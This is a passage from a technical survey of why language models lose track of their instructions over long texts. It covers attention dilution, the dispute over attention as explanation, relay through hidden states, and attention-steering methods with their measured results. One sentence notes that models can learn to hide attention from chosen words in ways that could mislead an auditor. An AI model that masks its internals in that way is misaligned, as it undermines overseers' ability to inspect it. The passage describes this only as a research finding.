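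Most unadjusted measurements show less attention to the instruction or prompt later in a conversation, later in a program and after a chain of reasoning. Much of this drop would occur even if every token had the same logit, because attention is divided among more tokens as the text grows. Length-adjusted attention stayed roughly steady in the first block of the model Xiang measured, and rose in its second block and in the last four layers of Qi and colleagues' models. It also rose where LLaMA2-7B's unadjusted share stayed flat as the text grew. These results fit this dilution of attention better than a recency bias that grows with distance. The best evidence for such a bias comes from the two papers on BLOOMZ models, which have that bias built in.

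Which layers matter is less clear. Chen and colleagues found the strongest preference for the input in the middle layers, and *When Thinking Fails* found the clearest difference between better and worse answers in the early to middle layers. Tian and Zhang measured only the last layer, citing earlier research that deeper layers better capture long-distance dependencies in code. Qi and colleagues measured only the last four. Both studies would miss any important differences in earlier layers.

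Averaging over heads can hide a specialised head. Suppose one head in a layer of 32 gives the instruction 90% of its attention and the others give it 1% each. If the others fall to 0.1%, the average drops by 23%, from 3.8% to 2.9%, even though the head that attends most to the instruction hasn't changed. Measuring a single head is also limited, because the other 1,023 heads in LLaMA2-7B may behave differently.

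All of these measurements come from open models, since companies don't normally give outsiders access to the attention weights of commercial models. They don't show whether attention to the instruction also falls in models such as GPT-5.4, which still followed most of its instructions after dozens of turns. Even for open models, the evidence linking attention to failure is limited. *When Thinking Fails* compares better and worse compliance only within single answers from two small models. Li and colleagues studied drift over a conversation, but they measured the fall in attention in one model and the fall in compliance in another.

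## From attention weight to influence on the answer

A low or falling attention share matters only if the instruction loses influence with it, which is the fourth premise of the attention explanation. A token's influence is the difference it makes to the output. *Ablation* measures this directly by removing the token, running the model again and comparing the results. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) points out that every ablation needs another run, whereas the model computes its attention weights anyway. The paper also reports that attention-based estimates of influence are accurate for some models but highly inaccurate for others.

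Dangal and Shakya compared small models by hiding four facts with invented names in Wikipedia text and testing whether each model ranked the right name above the other three. How steeply a model's attention fell with distance did not predict how well it did, but its capacity made a clear difference. This is only a weak test because they compared so few models.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

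The main arguments about this premise date from 2019 and concern text classifiers. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and changing them should change the prediction. Most of their models processed a text with a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that runs over the words in both directions. A single attention layer then averaged the resulting vectors, and the model used this average to decide, for example, whether a film review was positive.

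In one study, researchers deleted each word in turn and compared the change in the prediction with the word's attention weight. The correlation was about 0.3 for film reviews and between 0.05 and 0.14 for newsgroup posts, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same ranking. Comparing attention weights with gradients gave similar results.

Attention weights correlated much more strongly with gradients when each word's vector came from that word alone, rising from 0.37 to about 0.65 for film reviews. Jain and Wallace suspect that the BiLSTM causes the mismatch, because the vector at one word can contain information from all the others. A high weight on that position then doesn't show which word mattered. Transformers have the same problem from the second layer on, because every vector can contain information from earlier tokens.

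Jain and Wallace then changed the weights while keeping everything else fixed. In one negative review, the model attended strongly to the word "waste", but an alternative set of weights that emphasized "was" led to the same prediction. For many texts, they found very different weights that moved the prediction by no more than 0.01. Detecting diabetes in hospital records was an exception, because a few words reveal the diagnosis and moving attention off them changed a positive result.

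Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but disputed the second test. A model learns the parameters that compute its weights together with the rest of the network, but Jain and Wallace replaced those weights by hand, separately for each text. Many combinations of weights can be expected to produce the same result, because the classifier reduces an average film review of 179 words to a single number. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) adds that nobody would rely on the alternative weights as an explanation, because the model never produces them.

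Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the tasks needed attention by giving every word equal weight. A classifier of newsgroup posts then scored 0.934 on F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, compared with 0.942 with learned weights, so shuffling the weights can hardly change the predictions in a task like this. On the diabetes task, equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706.

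For a fairer test, they trained a second model to match the first one's predictions while attending as differently as possible. This worked, although the differences were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found. They then gave the weights to a simple network that processes each word separately. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to attend differently. The original weights therefore contained information about which words matter.

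Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a *plausible* explanation, which makes sense to people, from a *faithful* one, which describes how the model reached its prediction. They defend attention as a source of plausible explanations but advise caution about treating it as a source of faithful ones. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* gives another reason for caution by showing that models can learn to keep attention away from chosen words in ways that could mislead an auditor.

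To explain instruction forgetting, an attention-based account must be faithful, meaning that it identifies what caused the failure. A heatmap in which attention to the instruction fades may offer a plausible explanation without being faithful. Neither side of the dispute tested text generation, though, and results from a classifier with one attention layer may not carry over to a chatbot with a thousand heads.

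Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, examined individual heads in four translation models. They used gradients to estimate how the model's preference for the right translation would change if a head attended more to a particular relation between words. How much a head already attended to the relation did not reliably predict performance. They suspect that several heads have learned the same function. If so, an instruction could lose attention in one of these heads with little effect on the answer.

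### What a weight leaves out

Differences in the size of the value vectors can outweigh differences in attention. In an example from *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021), a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) therefore proposes to measure

$$\|\alpha_{ij}\,f(x_j)\|$$

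where $f(x_j)$ is the vector that token $j$ would contribute at full weight.

This correction matters more for comparisons between tokens than for changes over time. Because the instruction's cached value vectors never change, a head that halves the weight on every instruction token also halves those tokens' direct contribution. But Chen and colleagues compared attention to the instruction with attention to the input, and a difference in the size of the value vectors could have reversed their result.

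Attention sinks can also distort measured changes in attention over time. Suppose the first token of an instruction is a sink with 40% of a head's attention, and the remaining instruction tokens get 5%. If later text takes half of the sink's weight, the instruction's share falls from 45% to 25%, but the head may pass on the same information as before.

Even the size of a contribution doesn't show which way it pushes the answer. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) examined attention heads in a model when the prompt contradicted a fact the model had learned, as a prompt placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome would. Some heads pushed the model towards the false answer in the prompt and others towards the true one, but both groups attended mainly to the same token, the false answer. Similarly, attention to "green" in the instruction "never use the word green" could help a model avoid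 the word or make the model more likely to use it.

### Blocking the direct route

Researchers can test for relay by preventing certain tokens from attending to others. *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) blocks attention to a multiple-choice question. After Llama-3.1-8B wrote out its reasoning, the researchers stopped the tokens of the final answer from attending to the question in every layer and head, but left the answer options visible. On 500 easy science questions, accuracy was 93.4% with the block and 92.2% without it. On harder ones, it was 84.4% with the block and 86.2% without it.

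Once the reasoning exists, the answer hardly needs direct attention to the question. The question's content could still reach the answer through the words of the reasoning or through the hidden states at those words, which the model computed while it could attend to the question. Wang and colleagues replaced the reasoning with dots, which removed the first route but left the second, since the dots could still attend to the question and pass its content on through their hidden states. When the answer could not attend directly to the question, this replacement changed 61% of the answers to the easy questions, compared with 4% when it could. Random guessing among four options would change about 75%, so little of the question's content got through the dots.

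A second comparison supports the same conclusion. After fine-tuning the model to rely on its reasoning, Wang and colleagues deleted the question before the final answer instead of blocking attention to it. This also removes the question's traces from the hidden states. Accuracy fell only from 94.4% to 93.8% on the easy questions (three answers) and from 86.8% to 85.6% on the harder ones (six answers). Most of what the model needed was therefore in its written reasoning, although the fine-tuning may have made it more dependent on that text. The result may not apply to a formatting rule that the reasoning never mentions.

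In *Instruction Anchor*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a case where direct attention to the instruction is essential. They gave models such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B a picture and a text that supported different answers, and an instruction to use one of them. Blocking attention from the answer to the picture or text made little difference. Performance suffered much more when they blocked attention from the instruction tokens to the picture or text, so the models had gathered the information from these sources in the instruction tokens.

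Zhang and colleagues also applied each model's output matrix to the hidden states at the instruction tokens to see which answer those states favoured. In the deeper layers, they favoured the answer that complied with the instruction in over 95% of cases. When the researchers blocked attention from the answer to the instruction in these layers, the models became much worse at using the right source.

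The difference between the two studies probably comes from the layout. In *Instruction Anchor*, the instruction comes after the picture and text, so it can take in information from them. The answer follows closely, so there is little text in between to carry the instruction forward. In *CASE*, a chain of reasoning separates the question from the answer. An instruction at the start of a long conversation has even more text after it, but that text may be unrelated to the instruction.

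### Two prompts, one continuation

Xiang measured how much of a prompt remains in the hidden states as text accumulates. If two prompts lead a model to write two different texts, the hidden states may differ only because the texts do. Xiang therefore follows both prompts with the same human-written text from Wikipedia. If $x$ and $x'$ are the prompts and $c$ is the shared continuation, the difference after layer $\ell$ at token $t$ of the continuation is

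$$\Delta_\ell(t)=h_\ell(x'\,c,\,t)-h_\ell(x\,c,\,t)$$

Any difference must come from the prompts. For each pair, Xiang used eight continuations and kept the part of $\Delta$ shared by all eight. The pairs were of four kinds, with 100 of each: sentences that differ in one word, paraphrases, translations between English and French, and unrelated sentences.

The size of this common part falls roughly as a power law, $t^{-\alpha}$. If $\alpha$ is 1, the difference halves each time the text doubles, and a text 64 times as long leaves 1.6% of it. With an exponent of 0.6, 8% remains, and with 0.35, 23%. These are the exponents averaged over the four kinds of pairs:

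| Model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Last measured layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m, untrained | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Pythia-160m, trained | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-1b, untrained | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Pythia-1b, trained | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, untrained | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
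| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

In trained models, the exponent is mostly between 0.8 and 1 in the first two layers and about 0.55 to 0.7 in deeper ones. Surprisingly, the difference lasts longer in untrained models. Training therefore makes the prompt's effect fade faster, at least when the text that follows is unrelated to the prompt.

Prompts that differ more produce a larger initial difference, but it fades at nearly the same rate. In the last measured layer of the trained Pythia-160m, the exponent was 0.70 for unrelated sentences and 0.69 for sentences that differ in a single word. The difference between paraphrases faded somewhat more slowly, with an exponent of 0.59.

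The content of the continuation matters more. When Xiang put the Wikipedia sentences in random order, the exponents in the deeper layers of the trained Pythia-1b dropped by 0.09 to 0.18. Perhaps coherent text gives these layers more relevant recent material to attend to, which displaces the prompt, but Xiang hasn't tested this.

The measure may exaggerate how much a model forgets. An effect that varies with the text partly cancels out, because the measure keeps only what the continuations have in common. "Always reply in French" may well have such an effect, since the right French word depends on the topic. Without this cancellation, the exponent in the deeper layers of the trained Pythia-160m was 0.52 to 0.57 instead of 0.58 to 0.67, so the fading is slower but still substantial.

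These exponents also may not apply directly to chatbots. The prompts were ordinary sentences, not instructions, and the models had only been pretrained. Xiang notes that a model trained on dialogue may forget its system prompt at a different rate. The largest model has 1.5 billion parameters, and the work has a single author. The prompt was also irrelevant to the Wikipedia text after it, so remembering it would have done little to help the models predict that text. In a preliminary run, however, continuations the model wrote from the prompt gave exponents within 0.1 of those for human-written text.

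### How relay slows the fading

The proof of Xiang's theorem shows how relay can preserve a difference between prompts. Let $\delta_\ell(i)$ be the length of the difference vector at the $i$-th token of the continuation after layer $\ell$, and let $P$ be the length of the longer prompt. Then

$$\delta_\ell(i)\le K_1\,\delta_{\ell-1}(i)+\frac{K_2}{i}\sum_{j=1}^{i}\delta_{\ell-1}(j)+K_3\,\frac{P}{i}$$

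where the $K$'s are constants that depend on the weights. The term with $K_1$ is what the position already held one layer earlier. The term with $K_3$ is the direct path, which shrinks through dilution. The sum is relay: the position takes in an average of the differences that earlier tokens of the continuation have absorbed.

In the first layer, the tokens of the continuation are still identical in both runs, so only the direct path contributes and the difference shrinks as $P/i$. In the second layer, relay averages these differences:

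$$\frac1i\sum_{j=1}^{i}\frac{P}{j}\approx\frac{P\ln i}{i}$$

At the thousandth token, the logarithm is about 7, so if the constants are equal, relay contributes about seven times as much as the direct path. Tokens near the start of the continuation took in information from the prompt when it still made up much of the context, and later tokens can get that information from them.

Each further layer can add another factor of $\ln i$, so the bound for a model with $L$ layers has $L-1$ of these factors. They delay the loss but can't prevent it, because $i$ eventually outgrows any fixed power of $\ln i$. Xiang also solved a simplified model with uniform attention exactly and found the same logarithms, so they aren't an artefact of the proof.

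The simplified model describes untrained Pythia well. It predicts that the difference in the first layer is proportional to $P/(P+t)$. When Xiang fitted this curve to Pythia-1b, the fit gave a prompt length of 28.8 tokens, and the real average was 25.7. The model also explains why the measured exponent is 0.73 and not 1. At short distances the prompt is still a large part of the context, so its share falls by less than half when the continuation doubles in length. The first layers of untrained Qwen don't follow the prediction, possibly because its blocks have a different structure.

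For trained models, the bound is too loose to be informative at the lengths Xiang measured (at most 2,048 tokens). Exponents of 0.55 to 0.7 are therefore consistent with an eventual decay close to $1/t$, but the theorem doesn't predict them.

### Direct and relay paths during training

Xiang also divided the difference between the prompts into a part that later tokens take directly from the prompt and a part that they take from other tokens of the continuation. These are the results for layer 11 of Pythia-160m at three points in training:

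| | Untrained | Step 512 | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent of the direct part | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Exponent of the relayed part | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Exponent of the whole difference | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Relay's share of the squared difference, late in the text | 97% | 88% | 53% |

In the untrained network, the direct part of the difference fades at about the rate expected from dilution, while the relayed part hardly fades and soon makes up nearly all of the difference. By step 512, after about a billion tokens of training, relay has begun to lose information about the prompt, and the whole difference fades almost twice as fast as it did before training.

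In the last column, the whole fades faster than either of its parts, which can happen when the parts point in opposite directions. For example, if they go from 10 and −8 to 5 and −4.5, each loses about half of its size, but their sum falls from 2 to 0.5. Xiang warns that only the sum is reliable at this stage. Softmax weights add up to one, so any attention that leaves the prompt must go to the continuation, which links the two parts. The evidence that training weakens relay is therefore much stronger for step 512 than for the finished model.

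Fading began before attention sinks formed. In layer 11, the exponent rose from 0.41 at step 128 to 0.52 at step 256 and 0.68 at step 512. Meanwhile, attention in the deeper layers became much less uniform. Until step 1,000, the first token received at most 0.3% of the attention in every layer measured. Its share in layer 7 rose to 3.1% by step 4,000 and 8.9% by the end of training. Sinks therefore can't have started the fading in Pythia-160m, the only model whose training Xiang followed, though they may affect it later.

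Xiang then compared attention to the prompt with the decay of the difference. Attention predicted the decay exponent only around steps 512 to 1,000. At earlier steps, attention weights overestimated forgetting because they did not account for the relay that preserved the prompt's influence. At later steps, much of the weight on the prompt went to its first token and to delimiters, which contained nothing specific to the prompt. Adjusting the weights for the size of the value vectors did not solve the problem.

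This is the most direct evidence against using attention share to measure influence in language models. Attention still matters, since raising the prompt's attention logits largely stopped or even reversed the decay. It carries the prompt's influence to later tokens, but the sum of the weights on the prompt doesn't measure how much of that influence arrives.

### What the written text preserves

In ordinary use, a model writes the continuation itself, and the text can retain information about the prompt after the hidden states have lost it. Xiang tested this with Qwen2.5-0.5B and Pythia-160m. Each model continued each prompt 32 times, and a simple classifier then predicted which of two prompts had come first from the words in a short stretch of text (32 tokens for Qwen, 8 for Pythia). Random guessing would be right half the time.

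By 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer detect a changed detail, a paraphrase or a change of genre, but it could still recognise the prompt's language with 81% accuracy for Qwen and 84% for Pythia. The hidden states don't explain why language remained detectable, because when both prompts had the same continuation, the difference between languages faded almost as fast as the difference made by a single word. In the deeper layers of the trained Pythia-160m, the exponents were 0.54 to 0.65 for language and 0.61 to 0.69 for a single word.

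According to Xiang, the prompt sets the language of the first few words, and each later word then follows from text already in that language. The language can still change by chance. In Qwen, between 4 and 11 of the 32 continuations per scene changed language, mostly to Chinese, the model's dominant language. The probe used only three scenes, and no prompt told the model which language to write in, so it shows that earlier text can keep a model writing in the same language, but it doesn't measure how well a chatbot follows an instruction to use one.

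The theorem doesn't show how much this explanation accounts for. For a fixed text, it sets an upper limit on the prompt's remaining influence on each next token. But the sum of these limits grows without bound as the text gets longer, so many small effects could still add up. Xiang therefore treats the role of the written text as a question for experiment.

The text a model has already written can help it keep following an instruction such as "Always reply in French", because every sentence is in French. The first paragraphs don't help it follow an instruction such as "end the letter with a phone number", because nothing in them reflects that instruction.

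If this is right, instructions that visibly affect every reply, such as style rules, should last longer than those that rarely show, such as prohibitions. The results of Robinette and colleagues fit this only partly. Prohibitions lost a larger share of their effect than style rules in Llama3 70B, but not in Gemma2 27B. The comparison is rough because many replies in those conversations already broke the rule, and earlier violations in the context weaken an instruction.

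## Tests that raise attention to the instruction

According to the fifth premise of the attention explanation, models stop following an instruction because it has lost attention, so restoring that attention should make them follow it again. Researchers can test this with *attention steering*, which changes attention logits or weights while a model runs to increase attention to chosen tokens. The prompt and the model's parameters stay the same.

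### What a causal test needs

An experimenter first has to check that attention to the instruction has increased. Steering attention in one layer changes the vectors that reach the next, and if the chosen tokens include an attention sink, most of the added weight may go to the sink.

A test also needs a control, because attention weights always add up to one. If an instruction's share rises from 10% to 40%, all other tokens together lose a third of their weight. A chatbot that returns to French may then do so because the instruction has more influence, or because the user's English messages have less. Boosting some other part of the text equally strongly helps to separate these effects.

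Varying the strength of the boost gives a dose-response curve. If a lack of attention limits compliance, compliance should rise with the boost, at least until side effects set in. The experimenter has to measure these side effects too, since a chatbot that attends to little besides its instruction may no longer answer the user's question.

### Split-softmax

Li and colleagues designed *split-softmax* to counteract the falling attention they had measured in conversations. It rescales the weights in every head after the softmax. If $\pi$ is the system prompt's attention share and $k$ is a number between 0 and 1, the new weights are

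$$\alpha'_j=\begin{cases}\dfrac{\pi^k}{\pi}\,\alpha_j & \text{if } j \text{ is in the system prompt}\\[2ex] \dfrac{1-\pi^k}{1-\pi}\,\alpha_j & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Split-softmax changes the system prompt's share of attention from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$. With $k=0.5$, a share of 0.10 becomes 0.316. To do this, the method multiplies each weight on the system prompt by 3.16 and all other weights by 0.76. A smaller $k$ gives a stronger boost, and $k=1$ changes nothing.

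The correction is proportionally larger when the share is low. If the share would fall from 10% to 1% over a conversation, with split-softmax at $k=0.5$ it falls from 31.6% to 10% instead, ending where it would otherwise have started.

Li and colleagues compared this with two other methods. One repeats the system prompt before some of the user's messages. The other, *classifier-free guidance*, runs the model twice for every token, with and without the system prompt $s$. If $c$ is the conversation so far, the new probability of a token $w$ follows from

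$$\log\hat p(w)=\log p(w\mid c)+\alpha\,\big[\log p(w\mid s,c)-\log p(w\mid c)\big]$$

With $\alpha=1$ this is ordinary prompting. Larger values amplify the system prompt's effect on the next token, whatever mechanism produces that effect.

The test used LLaMA2-70B-chat and five system prompts, which gave 20 ordered pairs for conversations between two chatbots. To measure side effects, the researchers asked questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, in the middle of the conversations. With all three methods, stronger settings improved compliance and lowered MMLU accuracy. For the same loss of MMLU accuracy, compliance with split-softmax was at least as good as with the other two methods.

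At settings that lowered MMLU scores by similar amounts, the methods helped at different stages of a conversation. Classifier-free guidance worked very well in the first round but not in longer conversations. Split-softmax did better than repetition at the beginning, but repetition did better later. This counts slightly against the attention explanation, because split-softmax should help most in the later rounds, when the system prompt has lost the most attention. Perhaps it fell behind there because it only slows the decline in attention.

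Split-softmax raises the system prompt's share of attention in every head by construction, and its different settings show how the effect varies with the size of the increase. But it also takes attention away from the conversation partner's text, and chatbots in these conversations gradually adopt their partner's instruction. Some of the improvement could come from this reduced attention to the partner, and there was no control intervention to test for that.

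### A boost with a placebo

Xiang did use a placebo, in a test of how quickly a prompt's effect fades from the hidden states. The boost is designed to cancel dilution. If the prompt has $P$ tokens and a later token can attend to $n$ tokens in total, the boost adds

$$b=s\ln\frac{n}{P}$$

to its attention logits for the prompt, except for the prompt's first token. The strength $s$ runs from 0 to 1. With otherwise equal logits, a 50-token prompt followed by 4,950 other tokens would get about 1% of the attention without a boost, 9% with $s=0.5$ and 50% with $s=1$.

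The placebo gives the same boost to an equally long span at the start of the text that follows the prompt. These are the results for layer 11 of the trained Pythia-160m, where a lower exponent means slower fading:

| Strength | Exponent, prompt boosted | Rise in perplexity | Exponent, placebo | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | none | 0.65 | none |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.7% | 0.64 | 0.2% |
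| 0.5 | 0.48 | 2.6% | 0.63 | 1.3% |
| 0.75 | 0.36 | 7.1% | 0.59 | 4.2% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 16.1% | 0.53 | 10.3% |

With an exponent of 0.65, 7% of the difference between two prompts remains when the text grows 64 times as long. With the full boost, 35% remains, and with the full placebo, 11%. The placebo has some effect because it boosts tokens that come directly after the prompt and already carry information from it, which strengthens relay.

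Both boosts disturb the model and raise its perplexity, but the disturbance doesn't explain the slower fading. With $s=0.5$, boosting the prompt slowed the fading more than the full placebo did, while raising perplexity a quarter as much. The rise in perplexity also depends on whether the text is related to the prompt, and these continuations were unrelated to it. In a preliminary run on text that the model had written from the prompt, the boost with $s=0.5$ raised perplexity by 1.3% and the placebo by 1.7%.

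Xiang also fitted a separate strength for each head. This nearly stopped the fading in layer 11 of the trained model and slightly reversed it in earlier layers, but raised perplexity by at least 140%. Xiang concludes that dilution is necessary for the fading in these networks, but acknowledges that such strong boosts take a network far from its training conditions. The placebo makes this good evidence that attention carries the prompt's influence to later tokens, though it doesn't establish whether a chatbot disobeys because that influence has faded.

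### Keeping a model in French

To test instruction-following, Xiang told Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to answer only in French and had it write 2,048 tokens. A boost of $s=0.5$ raised the share of answers entirely in French from 31% to 94%. For the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, every boost tested raised the share from 84% to between 94% and 100%.

In the larger model, a constant boost worked as well as one that grows with the text and has the same average size. If dilution caused the switch to English or another language, we might expect the growing boost to work better, because it adds the most attention where dilution is greatest. But the two boosts are hard to tell apart at this length. For a 20-token system prompt, the growing boost with $s=0.5$ reaches 1.2 after 200 tokens and 2.3 after 2,048, and averages about 1.8. It therefore differs from a constant boost of 1.8 by less than 0.6 for most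 of the answer.

The same model also took part in conversations of eight turns, in which the user asked in English for the next chapter of a story. There were 32 conversations for each setting:

| Boost | Conversations entirely in French | French share in the last three turns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | not given separately (81% to 87% after the first turn) |
| Growing, weaker | 84% | 90% |
| Constant, weaker | 84% | 94% |
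| Growing, stronger | 91% | 96% |
| Constant, stronger | 88% | 94% |

The best result was 29 of 32 conversations, compared with 25 without a boost, so Xiang calls these differences trends. Replies were about 10% shorter with a boost.

The boosted model also referred to its instruction more often. Among the 1.5B model's single long answers, the share that did this in the second half rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%. Much of this was filler, because the test forced the model to keep writing after its story had ended. In the conversations, where replies could end naturally, the extra references came mostly in the first reply.

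The French tests had no placebo control. Boosting attention to the instruction also reduces attention to the user's English messages and to any English the model has already written, and either reduction could help keep the model writing in French.

### Selective Prompt Anchoring

Tian and Zhang wanted to counteract falling attention to the prompt in code generation, but their method, *Selective Prompt Anchoring*, doesn't change attention at all. It runs the model once with the full prompt and once with the important part replaced by meaningless mask tokens. If $f(E)$ and $f(E^{\text{mask}})$ are the resulting scores for the next token, the new scores are

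$$F=f(E^{\text{mask}})+\omega\,\big[f(E)-f(E^{\text{mask}})\big]$$

This has the same form as classifier-free guidance, with masking in place of deletion. Suppose the instruction is to count uppercase vowels. With the full prompt, the model gives "AEIOU" a score of 2.0 and "aeiou" 2.2, so it would choose the lowercase letters. With the instruction masked, the scores are 0.5 and 2.3. At $\omega=1.25$, the new scores are 2.375 and 2.175, so the model chooses the uppercase letters.

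On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python tasks, the method raised the share of tasks solved by DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B from 75.6% to 88.5%. The unmodified 33B version solved 81.7%. The average gain across six models was 7.4 points. However, Tian and Zhang used the method only on tasks where the model's first program had failed the tests, so it couldn't break programs that already worked. Any change to the scores is also likely to produce a different program, and some of these will pass by chance. When Tian and Zhang applied the method to every task, without using the tests, the average gain was 4.7 points.

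Performance rises to a peak and then falls as the boost to attention gets stronger. A strength of 1.25 improved performance in every setting. At higher strengths, the model eventually relies too heavily on the prompt and solves fewer tasks.

Tian and Zhang also divided HumanEval into thirds by prompt length and applied the method to every task. The average gain was 1.1 points for short prompts, 3.2 for medium ones and 11.7 for long ones. They see this as a sign that the method counters dilution, which they expect to be worse with long prompts. But the models already solved 74.3% of the short-prompt tasks and only 30.8% of the long-prompt tasks, so they had more room to improve on long prompts. Under equal logits, a longer prompt would also keep a larger share of the total attention as the code grows. After 400 tokens of code, a 150-token prompt would have 27% and a 300-token prompt 43%, although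 each token of the longer prompt would get less.

Another result fits the dilution account better. Llama-3.1 gained 3.1 points in truthfulness on TruthfulQA, where it writes out an analysis, but nothing on MMLU, where it picks a single answer and generates hardly any text that could draw attention away from the prompt.

On HumanEval, strengthening the whole natural-language description improved results by 5.5 points on average, while strengthening only the words that programmers had marked as important improved them by 3.7. If models failed because they neglected the key words of a task, strengthening only those words should have helped more. Tian and Zhang suggest that the model needs different parts of the prompt at different steps, and that separators and other unremarkable tokens also carry useful signals.

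These results show that amplifying a prompt's influence can produce better code. The method changes the output scores, so it would help in the same way if the prompt's influence were weak for reasons unrelated to attention.

### Steering attention to any instruction

PASTA, a method from 2023, lowers the attention weights of all tokens outside the instruction by adding $\ln\alpha$, with $\alpha$ below 1, to their logits. It does this only in selected heads, and finding useful ones takes around 1,000 training examples per task.

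Two methods from 2025 skip that search and steer every head in every layer. In *Spotlight Your Instructions*, Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025) set a target $\psi$ for the instruction's share of attention, $A$, and add $\ln(\psi/A)$ to the instruction's logits only when $A$ is below $\psi$. With a target of 10%, the new share is between 9.1% and 10%. In *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) introduce InstABoost, which adds the same constant $B$ to the instruction's logits in every head.

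The methods treat heads very differently. This table shows how each would change an instruction's share of attention in one head, using illustrative settings of $k=0.5$ for split-softmax, $\alpha=0.1$ for PASTA, a target of 10% for Spotlight and $B=2$ for InstABoost.

| Original share | Split-softmax | PASTA, if it selects this head | Spotlight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.1% | 9.1% | 0.07% |
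| 1% | 10% | 9.2% | 9.2% | 6.9% |
| 10% | 32% | 53% | 10% | 45% |
| 30% | 55% | 81% | 30% | 76% |

Spotlight most strongly changes heads that give the instruction little attention, and leaves heads unchanged if they already attend to it. InstABoost hardly changes the heads that give it little attention and strongly reinforces those that already attend to it. Since both methods improve compliance, we can't tell from the gains which heads had been giving the instruction too little attention, or whether any had.

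Venkateswaran and Contractor tested seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on the IFEval prompts, after separating each prompt's constraints from its task. On average, the models satisfied all constraints in 43.0% of the prompts without steering, 43.9% with PASTA and 50.7% with Spotlight. On a broader set of instructions, Spotlight helped most with instructions about structure, such as output formats and templates, and not at all with instructions about qualities such as being helpful or supportive.

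They also built 300 conversations with five user queries each and gave the instructions only at the beginning. Accuracy fell by an average of 18.2% over the five turns without steering and by 9.3% with it. In Granite 3.1 8B, steering reduced the drop from 22.1% to 6.3%. This is one of the more direct tests of whether steering reduces instruction drift, although the conversations were short and the answers were not particularly long.

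The evidence that compliance rises with the amount of attention is weaker. Accuracy on IFEval stayed fairly stable as the target share of attention changed, with no sign that compliance depended on the amount. Even the lowest target may have been high enough, however. At an extreme target, the output became incoherent.

In Llama 3.1 8B, steering a single head, or all the heads in one layer, often lowered accuracy below that of the unsteered model. Steering one head in every layer raised accuracy, and steering all heads in all layers worked best. Venkateswaran and Contractor take this as a sign that information about the instruction is spread across the model.

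Guardieiro and colleagues offer a theory of why too much steering does harm. In their simplified model, each part of the text supplies rules, and attention determines how much each applicable rule contributes. If $m$ rules come from the instruction and $k$ from elsewhere, a boost of $B$ multiplies the strength that the other rules need to override the instruction by about

$$\frac{m\,e^{B}+k}{m+k}$$

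With one instruction rule and nine others, this is 1.6 for $B=2$ and 16 for $B=5$. The weight on each of the other rules shrinks by the same factor. Some of those rules come from the user's question, so a strong boost can produce a reply that follows the instruction but doesn't answer the question.

They checked the theory on a small network trained to solve logic puzzles. Adding a misleading suffix made the network lose a fact or fail to apply a rule, and repeating the suffix made such failures more likely. With a larger boost, it took more repetitions to cause a failure. Accuracy on puzzles without a suffix fell from 99.6% to 99.3% at $B=2.5$.

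In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, InstABoost matched or outperformed plain instructions, PASTA and Spotlight across 15 tasks, including expressing an emotion, adopting a persona and answering questions. Guardieiro and colleagues also found that Spotlight made answers less relevant. However, when Venkateswaran and Contractor had a separate model compare answers with and without Spotlight, it preferred those with Spotlight at rates mostly between 50% and 60%. The two papers used different models and tasks, so their results don't establish which method has smaller side effects.

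### More attention to function words

Dangal and Shakya found no reliable gain from a similar intervention. They increased attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation, which they thought might relay information between distant parts of a text. To do this, they added a constant $\delta$ of up to 2 to the attention logits of these tokens in every head and layer. At $\delta = 2$, average attention to the tokens rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B.

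The boost did not significantly improve results in GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B. In OPT-1.3B, results improved by an average of 1.6 percentage points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and worsened by 0.3 points at 40 to 90. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, they worsened by up to 5 points, but this finding comes from only two runs.

The increase in attention was small for such a large boost. Adding 2 to a token's logit multiplies its unnormalised weight by 7.4, so boosting an instruction that has 10% of the attention would raise its share to 45%. If the final weight of the boosted tokens rises by only 16% to 24%, they must already have had about 80% of the attention in a typical head, or the effect must have varied greatly between heads. Dangal and Shakya also verified the increase only at a distance of five tokens, although the null results at 40 to 90 tokens matter more here.

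Inserting new commas between content words worked better than boosting existing tokens. In GPT-2, at a distance of 80 tokens, the commas lowered the probability of the correct word by 0.007, while randomly inserted words lowered it by 0.029. The random words went into different positions from the commas, which could explain part of this difference. Dangal and Shakya suggest that a new comma gives the model another hidden state in which to gather information, whereas a boost only directs more attention to existing states.

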